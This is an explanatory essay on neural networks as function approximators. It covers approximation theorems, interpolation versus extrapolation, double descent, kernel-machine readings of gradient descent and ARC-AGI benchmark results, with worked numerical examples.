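# Neural networks as function approximators: what learning does and does not establish about meaning

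## What does it mean to say that a neural network approximates a function?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers set the parameters with a procedure instead of choosing them one by one. They collect examples, each an input paired with the output they want, and the procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are close to those in the examples. Networks made this way can read handwriting, recommend films and, in the case of large language models, write text. Mathematically, adjusting the parameters this way is function approximation. A function is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and a function approximator is a system whose parameters are adjusted so that the function it computes is close to the desired one.

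Few people dispute that description, but there is disagreement about how much follows from it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) observes that people ask both how a network could succeed at hard tasks without genuine understanding and how it could fail at easy ones if it had any. Sceptics hold that a device for fitting curves mimics competence without grasping meaning, while their opponents hold that some degree of understanding best explains what these devices can do.

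The disagreement is sharpest when the examples come from people. Suppose someone labels a photograph of a face "angry", and a network trained on many such examples outputs "angry" for a new face. That output might be about anger, or about what annotators tend to write about faces. Whether anything inside the network is about either is a separate question.

### Parameters, loss and training

A network is often written as f(x, θ), where x is the input, a list of numbers, and θ is all the parameters. The network computes f using units arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. The most common choice is the rectified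 linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The nonlinearity is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Without it, even a network with a hundred layers could represent only straight-line relationships between input and output.

Training needs a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For numerical outputs, a common choice is the mean squared error, the average of (f(x, θ) − y)² over the examples, where y is the desired output. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

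The smallest case is f(x) = wx with a single parameter, w = 1, and one example, where the input 0.5 should give 0.25. The output is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.0625. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 0.25, which is positive, so lowering w reduces the error. Subtracting 0.4 times the derivative lowers w to 0.9, the output to 0.45 and the squared error to 0.04. Training a large network repeats this kind of step for billions of parameters over many examples.

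The output attached to a training example is its label. In Freeborn's illustration, the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, flattened into lists of 784 numbers, and the labels are "cat" and "not a cat". The network outputs a probability distribution over the labels, which here is two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A common loss for such classifiers is the negative log likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the example's label. If the label is "cat" and the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The calculation doesn't refer to cats, so a lower loss means only that the network's outputs match the labels more closely, regardless of who supplied the labels or why.

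Language models fit the same scheme. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network maps a stretch of text to a probability for every token that might come next. The label is the token that did come next in the source text, so no one has to annotate anything for this stage. Davis (2024), in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, describes large language models as approximating the next-token function of internet text. Because the same opening words continue differently in different documents, training approximates a function from a text to a probability distribution over next tokens, rather than to a single token. A separate step picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

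Developers want a network to give good outputs for inputs that were not among its training examples, so they hold back part of the data as test data and measure the loss there after training. Low loss on the test data is evidence that the network has done more than store its examples. But test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so this evidence covers only the range of inputs found in that source. The range and frequency of inputs in the source are called the training distribution.

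### Squaring a number with four straight lines

A case small enough to check by hand shows what a good fit does and does not guarantee. Suppose the intended function, the mapping the developers want, is x² for inputs between 0 and 1. Four ReLU units are enough for a fair approximation:

f(x) = 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Below 0.25 only the first unit is active, and the graph is a line with slope 0.25. At 0.25 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes 0.75. The slope becomes 1.25 at 0.5 and 1.75 at 0.75. The graph therefore has four straight pieces of equal width whose ends lie on the curve. Between its ends each piece runs slightly above the curve, by at most a quarter of the square of its width. The width is 1/4, so the largest error is 1/64. With eight pieces the width is 1/8 and the largest error is 1/256. Doubling the number of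 pieces divides the largest error by four, so a little over 500 pieces are enough to bring it below one millionth.

| Input x | Output of the four-piece network | x² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.03125 | 0.015625 | 1/64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 4 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows lie outside the interval. To the right of 1, the final piece continues with its slope of 1.75, which gives 2.75 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Adding pieces between 0 and 1 hardly helps. Eight pieces give 2.875, and with more pieces the value approaches 3 but stays below it, because the slope of the last piece approaches the curve's slope at x = 1, and the curve gets steeper beyond that point. The approximation can be made as accurate as anyone likes inside the interval while the error at x = 2 stays above 1.

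Suppose the training examples were the five points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each paired with its square. The network fits all five exactly, so its training loss is zero. A test at 0.125 would reveal the error of 1/64, but tests on inputs between 0 and 1 would not show what happens at 2.

The picture carries over to larger networks with ReLU units. When there are many inputs, the pieces are flat, many-dimensional facets, and within each facet the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Freeborn trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 24 units, on 262,144 points from a mathematically defined landscape with a central peak, ripples and a crater. The learned surface has the right overall shape, but up close it consists of flat panels. Freeborn holds that networks of this kind, taken literally, are sophisticated curve fitters, but argues that they often achieve a form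 of understanding all the same. Whether such a network merely interpolates between its examples is harder to settle than it looks, because people use "interpolate" in several senses.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The squaring example generalises. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

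G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here σ is a continuous sigmoidal function, one that approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative inputs. Let g be any continuous function on the unit cube, the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. Cybenko proved that some sum of this form stays within ε of g at every point of the cube. The proof sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

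Later papers widened the conditions. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that σ need not be sigmoidal, only continuous, bounded and not constant, and that the cube can be replaced by any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that for locally bounded, piecewise continuous activation functions, the property holds if and only if the function is not a polynomial. This result covers the ReLU, which is unbounded and so falls outside the main theorems of the two earlier papers. The constants b also matter. If σ is the sine and there are no constants, every sum is an odd function, meaning its value changes sign when x does, so no sum can approximate the cosine.

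These results guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning". A reader who replied to Davis's essay gave sparse parity with noise as an example of this gap. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the output depends on whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions is odd or even, with occasional errors. A tiny circuit computes this function almost perfectly, but according to the reply, computer scientists believe that finding the rule from examples takes an enormous amount of computation.

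The theorem also assumes the target function is known at every point, whereas a training procedure has only a finite set of examples, and infinitely many continuous functions pass through any finite set of points. It leaves open how many examples are enough, which of these functions a network will learn, and how large the network must be. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because the difficulty grows so quickly with the number of inputs. If the range of each input is cut into four pieces, a single input gives four cells, but the 784 inputs of a small image give a number of cells with 473 digits. Networks in use classify images with vastly fewer units than that, which suggests that the functions people care about are far from typical, though the theorem does not explain why.

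The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the compact set, so the squaring network's output at x = 2 could be far from 4 without contradicting it. Hornik distinguishes two ways to measure how close an approximation is, by the largest error anywhere in the region or by the average error, weighted by how often each input occurs. Training normally lowers an average over the examples, which can be low even if the network makes large errors on inputs that are rare in the training distribution.

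The theorem implies very little about minds, because polynomials can also approximate any continuous function. Karl Weierstrass showed in the nineteenth century that they can do so as closely as one likes on a closed interval, and the proof by Leshno and colleagues uses his result. They first show, for smooth activation functions, that combinations of units can come arbitrarily close to every power of x, and therefore to every polynomial. Weierstrass's theorem then extends this to every continuous function. (A polynomial activation function fails only because it fixes the maximum degree in advance. Adding cubics together, for example, never produces a higher power than a cube.) Nobody concludes from this that polynomials understand what they are fitted to. Nor is the fact that a polynomial could match some system's behaviour over a limited range evidence that the system lacks understanding.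 A person who sorts photographs into cats and everything else also realises a mapping from inputs to outputs, and one could approximate that mapping too.

### From the world to a number, and back to a claim

The squaring network takes a number and returns a number. A tiler could use it to get the area of a square tile from the length of its side. A gambler could use it to get the chance that two independent events both happen when each has probability x. The parameters are the same in both uses. Whether 0.25 is an area or a probability depends on how people use the network. So does whether its output at x = 2 counts as a failure, since a tile can have a side of two metres but no event has a probability of 2.

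Every application of a network therefore involves more than the function f. Someone starts with a thing in the world, such as an animal in a garden. A camera and some software encode it as 784 numbers, which leave out whatever the camera did not capture. The network turns those numbers into a raw output, such as 0.8. People then apply a decoding rule, which turns that output into a claim or an action. Cybenko's paper contains a simple rule for deciding whether a point belongs to a given region. Without any training or assumptions about meaning, one builds a sum that approximates 1 inside the region and 0 well away from it, then guesses "inside" when the output is at least one half.

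The people who use the network choose the threshold of one half. With a threshold of 0.9, the same output of 0.8 would give the opposite answer, and where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, users may well prefer a threshold of 0.1. Some errors near the edge of the region are unavoidable, because a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1. Cybenko proved that the total volume of misclassified points can be made as small as one likes, but noted that this guarantee does not determine where those points lie. They might include the inputs that matter most to the users.

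Once the stages are separate, an output of 0.8 from the cat classifier raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the output means according to the words or scale that makers and users attach to it. By this convention, 0.8 means that the image shows a cat with probability 0.8, and it would still mean this if the network were very inaccurate. The arithmetic of the last layer ensures that the outputs for "cat" and "not a cat" add up to 1, but not that eight in ten of the images with an output of 0.8 show cats.

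Another question is what the output indicates, meaning what it is reliable evidence of, whatever people call it. Suppose that nearly all the cat pictures in the training data were taken indoors and nearly all the others outdoors. A high output might then be better evidence that a picture was taken indoors than that it shows a cat. To find out, one has to vary the animal and the background independently and see which the output follows. Neither the label "cat" nor the loss on the original test data is enough to tell, because cats and indoor backgrounds go together in those data.

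The remaining question is about content, meaning what the system's own internal state represents, if anything. A column of mercury indicates temperature, and a printed scale gives its height a conventional meaning, but most people would hesitate to say that the mercury itself represents anything. Whether a network is like the mercury or like an animal that sees a cat depends on what representation is and on what happens inside the network. A network could represent something even when the conventional meaning is wrong, for example if it represents sofas but people label its output "cat". Its output could also indicate cats very reliably without the network representing anything.

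Freeborn's account of understanding includes the links between these stages. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target and "stable bridge principles" that couple the model to that target. On this view, a good fit between numbers is at most one part of understanding, because the model must also be coupled to its target.

### The dispute over names

Much of the confusion between these questions comes from vocabulary, a problem programmers have long known about. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, scolded his own field for giving pieces of programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treating the names as findings. Ireson-Paine, in a short appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, points out that McDermott admits to the mistakes he ridicules. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post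 named after McDermott's phrase for such names, reproduces his remedy, which is that the researcher should call the main loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* describes a similar case, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain a piece of psychology.

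The same test applies to the labels on training examples. If we replace "cat" with "G1" and "not a cat" with "G2" throughout the data, training goes through the same steps towards the same parameters. The new labels lack the conventional meaning of the old ones, but the output still indicates whatever it indicated before. Mathematicians also use suggestive wording. Hornik writes in his abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned", but he proves only that suitable parameters exist.

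In his essay, Davis follows McDermott in replacing suggestive terms with technical ones, but does so for a whole field. He jokingly renames neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions bring, becomes "success-antecedent computation boosting". He does this because he thinks "training" suggests a wild animal that might turn on its master, whereas the textbooks he had been reading describe techniques for fitting statistical models to data.

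His best example is a 2013 system that played Atari games from the pixels on the screen. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for every game state and a column for every action, where each entry estimates the future score. The table is useless when states vary continuously, because the same combination of paddle positions, ball position and ball velocity almost never comes up twice. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar states. This description explains what was new far better than saying that a digital brain taught itself to play, and it makes the result no less impressive.

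Davis concedes that functions are so general that he cannot rule out one that implements an agent. He also does not claim that function approximators are harmless. He describes a system that searches for actions and scores them by how much money they bring into a bank account. If theft raises the balance, an ordinary approximation will steer the system towards theft, and the fault lies in the choice of function.

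Several readers objected that the new vocabulary has connotations of its own. One complained that "function approximator" makes most people think of a polynomial drawn through a handful of dots, which differs from deep learning in many respects. Another pointed out that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are not even piecewise linear. A third thought the essay committed the familiar fallacy of the word "just". If a language model is just next-token prediction, that shows how much next-token prediction can involve. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, though Davis had not claimed that the mathematics makes the systems simple or safe. McDermott's renaming, likewise, only removes a name that should never have counted as evidence. G0034 may still carry out some part of understanding, but someone would have to show that by other means.

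The objection most relevant to content was that the essay describes what a network computes but not how. One reader wrote that a theory that considers only inputs and outputs can't account for the internal structure researchers have reported in language models, such as parse trees and world models. Another proposed "approximative function calculators" as a better name, since some process inside has to produce the output, and suggested that in chess this process might well include looking ahead at possible moves.

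An input–output description leaves out how a program computes its answer. For example, three programs could each return the square of any whole number n from 1 to 100 in a different way. The first multiplies n by itself, the second adds up the first n odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 and so on), and the third looks the answer up in a stored list. All three compute the same function over that range, so you can't tell them apart by their outputs. But only the second keeps a running total that passes through all the smaller squares before reaching the answer.

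## Do trained networks only interpolate between their examples?

Many sceptics about machine understanding rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Training fits a curve through a set of examples.
2. A fitted curve is good only between its points.
3. A system that is good only between its examples does not understand what they are about.

Some critics conclude that trained networks understand nothing, however well they perform, and often summarize the argument by saying that networks "only interpolate". Freeborn calls the dispute over this claim a proxy battle. Researchers want to know whether a network has learned real structure, but they argue about interpolation because it seems easier to define.

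The meaning of "interpolate" changes over the course of the sceptics' argument. When they discuss fitting a curve, it often means matching every training example exactly, which concerns only the training loss. When they discuss where a curve is accurate, it concerns where a new input lies. The usual definition is that the input lies inside the convex hull of the examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. (For pins on a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.) When they discuss understanding, they tend to mean filling gaps between familiar cases. The most careful version of this idea places the gaps along the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which many researchers think natural data such as photographs lie.

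For a network with one number as its input, like the one that approximated x², the two geometric senses coincide. With two inputs, they can differ. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the examples are its rightmost, topmost, leftmost and lowest points. Their convex hull is the square with those four points as corners. The point (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the rightmost and topmost examples along the circle, lies between two examples in that sense but is outside the square. The centre of the circle is inside the square, but no data occur there. Whether the network matches the four examples exactly does not affect where either point lies.

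### Matching every example exactly

Statisticians long regarded an exact fit as a warning sign, because real data contain errors and a curve that passes through every point has fitted the errors as well as the pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks could fit labels that had no connection to the images. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and gave each of the 50,000 training images a class at random. An image network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained with the same settings as for the correct labels, matched every random label. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

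When the researchers trained the same network on the true labels, it again matched every training label, but this time it classified 85.75% of test images correctly, and about 89% when they also cropped the training images at random. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in the network they trained on it.

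The network, training method and training accuracy were the same in both runs, but in one the network had only stored its labels, while in the other it had learned something that carried over to new photographs. An exact fit is therefore not evidence for or against rote storage. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the network fitted the noise while still capturing the remaining signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the now-standard reading that the size and design of a network cannot by themselves explain how well it predicts.

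Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens when a model grows beyond the size needed to fit its training examples exactly. In their clearest experiment, they used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. As they added units, the test error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted. It peaked at 10,000 units, where the network had just enough units to fit every example and was useless for telling digits apart. The error then fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. This curve is now known as double descent. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, showed the same pattern, with the threshold for an exact fit near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

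In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found this curve in larger networks. They trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing 15% of the training labels with wrong ones, and the test error peaked around the width at which the networks first fit the training labels exactly. The test error could also fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trained for longer. In a translation task, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the extra data moved them back to the point where they could only just fit all of it. The peak was highest when many labels were wrong. Without wrong labels, it flattened to a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on a harder dataset with 100 classes.

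An exact fit can ruin predictions or leave them almost untouched. Suppose the right answer is 0 for every input between 0 and 1, and there are eleven examples at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The example at 0.5 is mislabelled as 1. Exactly one polynomial with eleven coefficients passes through all eleven points, and at an input of 0.05 it reaches about 4.9. A function that is 0 everywhere except for a spike of width 0.002 around 0.5 also fits every example exactly, but it is wrong for only one new input in 500. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a similar intuition for networks. At the threshold, there is in effect only one function that fits, and making it fit the noisy labels ruins its overall shape. Far beyond the threshold, many functions fit, and training can find one that fits the noisy labels and still predicts well.

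A network that fits wrong labels still has a gap between its training and test errors. If 15% of the labels in a test set are wrong in the same random way as in the training set, even a perfect classifier disagrees with 15% of them, so a network with zero training error must have a gap of at least 15 percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) shows this in general form. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the classical theory, which gives guarantees for sufficiently restricted sets of functions and leaves open what happens without a guarantee. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to larger models containing smoother functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem linking the smoothness or simplicity of an individual function to good prediction,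 so the choice among functions that fit still needs an explanation.

Later work has made double descent look less strange. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before Belkin's paper and reproduces it in a linear model. Part of the surprise may also come from judging a model's complexity by its number of parameters, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns may be a poor measure. In an extreme example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, the family of curves sin(αx) has a single adjustable parameter, α, but can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of any number of suitably placed points. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on test inputs and finds that, beyond the threshold, this number falls as the network grows.

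Some networks also do not fit their examples exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that an exact fit to ImageNet might require a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had. Language models cannot fit their examples exactly even in principle, because different words can follow the same opening.

### Inside the convex hull

If "between the examples" means inside their convex hull, we can check directly whether networks only interpolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that when each input consists of more than about 100 numbers, a new input almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. An image of 784 pixels is far above that threshold.

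The reason is that a point inside the hull cannot lie beyond the examples in any direction, and every added dimension brings more directions. In particular, each number in the new input must lie within the range the examples cover. Suppose each number has only a 1% chance of falling outside its range, independently of the others. The probability that all 784 are within range is then 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 1 in 2,600, and even an input with every number in range can be outside the hull.

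Balestriero and colleagues build on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the examples approaches 1 if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, and 0 if there are fewer. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and a 116-digit number for 784 dimensions.

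The researchers also tested three standard image collections, because real images are not spread evenly through a ball. They kept only a small patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels and was negligible long before they reached full images. A trained network turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, and test images might fall inside the hull more often in that form. To check this, the researchers repeated the count with the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet computes just before its final layer, using random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of them.

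| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

In this sense, the claim that image networks work only between their examples is false, because they work almost entirely outside the convex hull, and often work well. But this is little evidence of understanding. A program that stores every training image and gives each new one the label of the nearest stored image also makes nearly all its predictions outside the hull, and nobody would say it understands what a cat is. The hull is a bad measure of how new an input is, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that it does not indicate how well a model will predict.

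### Between examples along the manifold

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has long argued that deep learning generalises only locally. Freeborn reports his view that, in many cases, the interpolation that matters is along the data manifold rather than within the convex hull. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs occupy a thin, curved surface among them. Training unfolds this surface, so that averaging between neighbouring examples gives good answers. A new photograph of a cat can therefore be outside the convex hull but between known cats on the surface, like the point at (0.71, 0.71) on the circle.

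The two positions are compatible. Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for the hull to contain a new point does not depend on the dimension of the manifold. Even when their data lay along a single winding curve, that number grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right. On this view, most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation on the manifold, and networks are likely to do badly on inputs off the manifold.

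That last claim is hard to test because nobody knows exactly which pictures lie on the manifold of photographs. If a network succeeds on a strange picture, a defender of the claim can say the picture was on the manifold, and if it fails, that the picture was off it. Used this way, the claim is compatible with any result. Defining the manifold by the network's internal numbers makes the problem worse, because those numbers come from the same training whose success they are supposed to explain.

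The claim that networks only interpolate becomes testable when someone fixes the manifold, or at least a measure of distance, before looking at the network's answers. The easiest way is to generate the data from a known variable. An experimenter could train a network on digits tilted by 0 to 30 degrees and by 60 to 90 degrees, then test it at 45 and 150 degrees. Regardless of how the network answers, 45 degrees lies between the training examples and 150 lies beyond them.

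We don't know the manifold on which natural data lies, so we need an independent measure of how much new data differs from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained a separate, simple model to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant that it could not, and a score of 1 meant that it always could. This score doesn't locate the manifold, since a model might recognise new pictures by a harmless difference in brightness. It is still useful because it can conflict with the network's results, whereas an explanation invented afterwards is made to fit them.

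### Weighted comparisons with stored examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, tried to settle the matter by proof. A kernel machine stores its training examples and answers a new query by comparing it with each of them:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the weights a determine how much each stored example counts. Domingos argues that if every trained network has this form, networks memorise the examples and match new inputs against them. Many researchers believe instead that networks discover new representations of their data.

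The smallest case from the previous section shows why the formula holds. The network was f(x) = wx, with w = 1 and one example pairing 0.5 with 0.25. A step of gradient descent lowered w to 0.9, so the output at a new input of 2 fell from 2 to 1.8. We can calculate the same change without mentioning w by multiplying the step size, the slope of the loss at the example, and the similarity between the example and the new input. The step size is 0.4, and the slope is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. For this network, the similarity is the product of the two inputs, 0.5 × 2 = 1. Multiplying the three gives 0.2, and the output moves by that amount in the direction that reduces the example's error.

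In a larger network, two inputs are similar to the extent that the same small changes to the parameters move both outputs together. Each training step therefore shifts the output for a new input by a sum of contributions from the training examples, each in proportion to that example's similarity to the new input. Domingos adds up these contributions over all of training, assuming infinitely small steps. The trained network's output is then the untrained network's output plus a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples.

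But an ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed weight, whereas in Domingos's formula the weight depends on the new input. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof but maintains that the weights play a similar role. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence "difficult to interpret". The difficulty is serious, because if the weights can vary freely from one input to the next, almost any function can be written as a comparison with stored examples. For each input, one example can be given whatever weight produces the desired answer, and all the others a weight of zero. We therefore learn little from the form of the equation, and any limit on what networks can do has to come from how training produces the weights and similarities.

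Courtois and colleagues offer a cleaner version of Domingos's theorem. They keep the sum spread over the moments of training, so the weights no longer depend on the new input, but the measure of similarity changes as the parameters change. A network acquires this measure largely through training, whereas someone usually chooses an ordinary kernel machine's measure in advance. Learning what to treat as similar is much of what people mean by learning a representation. Domingos also notes that the peaks of a wave can be similar in his sense however far apart they are, so his theorem does not limit a network to inputs near its examples.

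The experiments by Courtois and colleagues give evidence for both answers. They trained an image network to fill in the inside of a shape, given only its outline. A simple rule solves the problem: move along each row of pixels from left to right, count the outline pixels passed so far, and fill while the count is odd. The network had evidently not learned this rule. It reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in its training data, but on one shape that was more convoluted, the overlap between the area it filled and the correct area was only 51% of the total area the two covered.

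Courtois and colleagues then reduced the problem to single rows of 128 cells and designed a network whose structure suits the rule. They trained it on 10,000 rows with ten marked cells each, out of more than 100 trillion possible such rows, and tested it on rows with twenty. The error was about one in ten million, so in this case gradient descent had found the rule itself. But narrower versions failed unless they started very close to the solution, and a slight change to the design stopped the network from converging. Courtois and colleagues largely accept Domingos's conclusion that training yields only an interpolation of the data. Their own counterexample fits poorly with that conclusion, because the theorem covers networks that find the rule as well as those that miss it.

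### What happens outside the training range

The most cited example of failure comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. He trained a small network on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, using a few even numbers as examples. According to Freeborn, the network handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

Whether 7 lies between 6 and 8 depends on how the numbers are encoded. It does if each number is a single input. With one input for each binary digit, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. If the training examples are all even, the last input is always 0, so every odd number lies outside their convex hull. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the last input never change during training, and the network can learn nothing about what to do when that input is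 1. A person sees one rule for every digit, but nothing in the examples or the training method forces the network to treat the last digit like the others.

Across eight datasets of images and text and three kinds of loss, Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best answer one could give without looking at the input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each label in training. If 30% of the training images were cats, the output for "cat" would tend to drift towards 0.3 as the pictures became stranger. This pattern is more orderly than the wild and overconfident answers that engineers commonly expect networks to give to unfamiliar inputs.

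The researchers traced the drift to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals there, so the constants that each layer adds came to dominate the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. The researchers do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

The drift also changes what the output is evidence of. An output of 0.3 may be reasonable evidence about the animal in an ordinary photograph, but on a picture far from the training data it mostly reflects how common cats were in the training set. The output alone doesn't show which case applies. Developers can use the drift to make networks more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the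 same label earns −3.5 on average, so declining is the best constant policy, and the networks drifted towards declining on unfamiliar inputs.

### Puzzles meant to be unlike the examples

Chollet also built a test, ARC-AGI, for systems that only recombine what they have seen. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, green lines enclose some of the black cells, and the enclosed cells are yellow in the "after" grids. This is the shape-filling problem again, except that the solver sees a handful of examples instead of a large database, and the next task has a different rule. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning.

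Language models scored poorly on version 1 of ARC-AGI for years. Chollet (December 2024), in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, reported 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, which reached 87.5% with far more computation. o3 had trained on part of the public task set, though not on the tasks in the test. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, gives 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per task. OpenAI (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98.5% for its own model.

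When version 2 of the tests appeared in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, announced that plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits. In February 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a verified score of 77.1%.

Scores on version 3 rose even faster. People can solve all its environments, but the best score by a model in the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), was 0.50%. By July the foundation had measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September it published two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score used features OpenAI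 designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game. Only the lower score allows a fair comparison with other models, and the 37-point gap means that neither score measures the trained network alone.

These results count against the prediction that trained networks would fail at such tasks. A defender of the manifold view can reply that developers now train on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, so new puzzles lie between old ones. That may be partly true, since the organisers can keep individual tasks secret but not the general style of a published test. But if interpolation can now handle games whose rules the player must discover, it is no longer much of a limitation. For the claim that networks only interpolate to keep its force, its defenders would have to name in advance a kind of task that interpolation cannot handle.

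Even if a network only interpolates in each step, a system that runs it many times may not be limited to interpolation. The counting rule for filling shapes, for example, repeats one small operation along a row of pixels. If the next pixel belongs to the outline, the operation switches between filling and not filling; otherwise it carries on as before. There are only four possible cases, and all four could appear in the network's training data. Yet repeating the operation handles rows of any length, including rows unlike any in that data. A language model that writes out long intermediate steps, or plays a game move by move, applies its network repeatedly in the same way.

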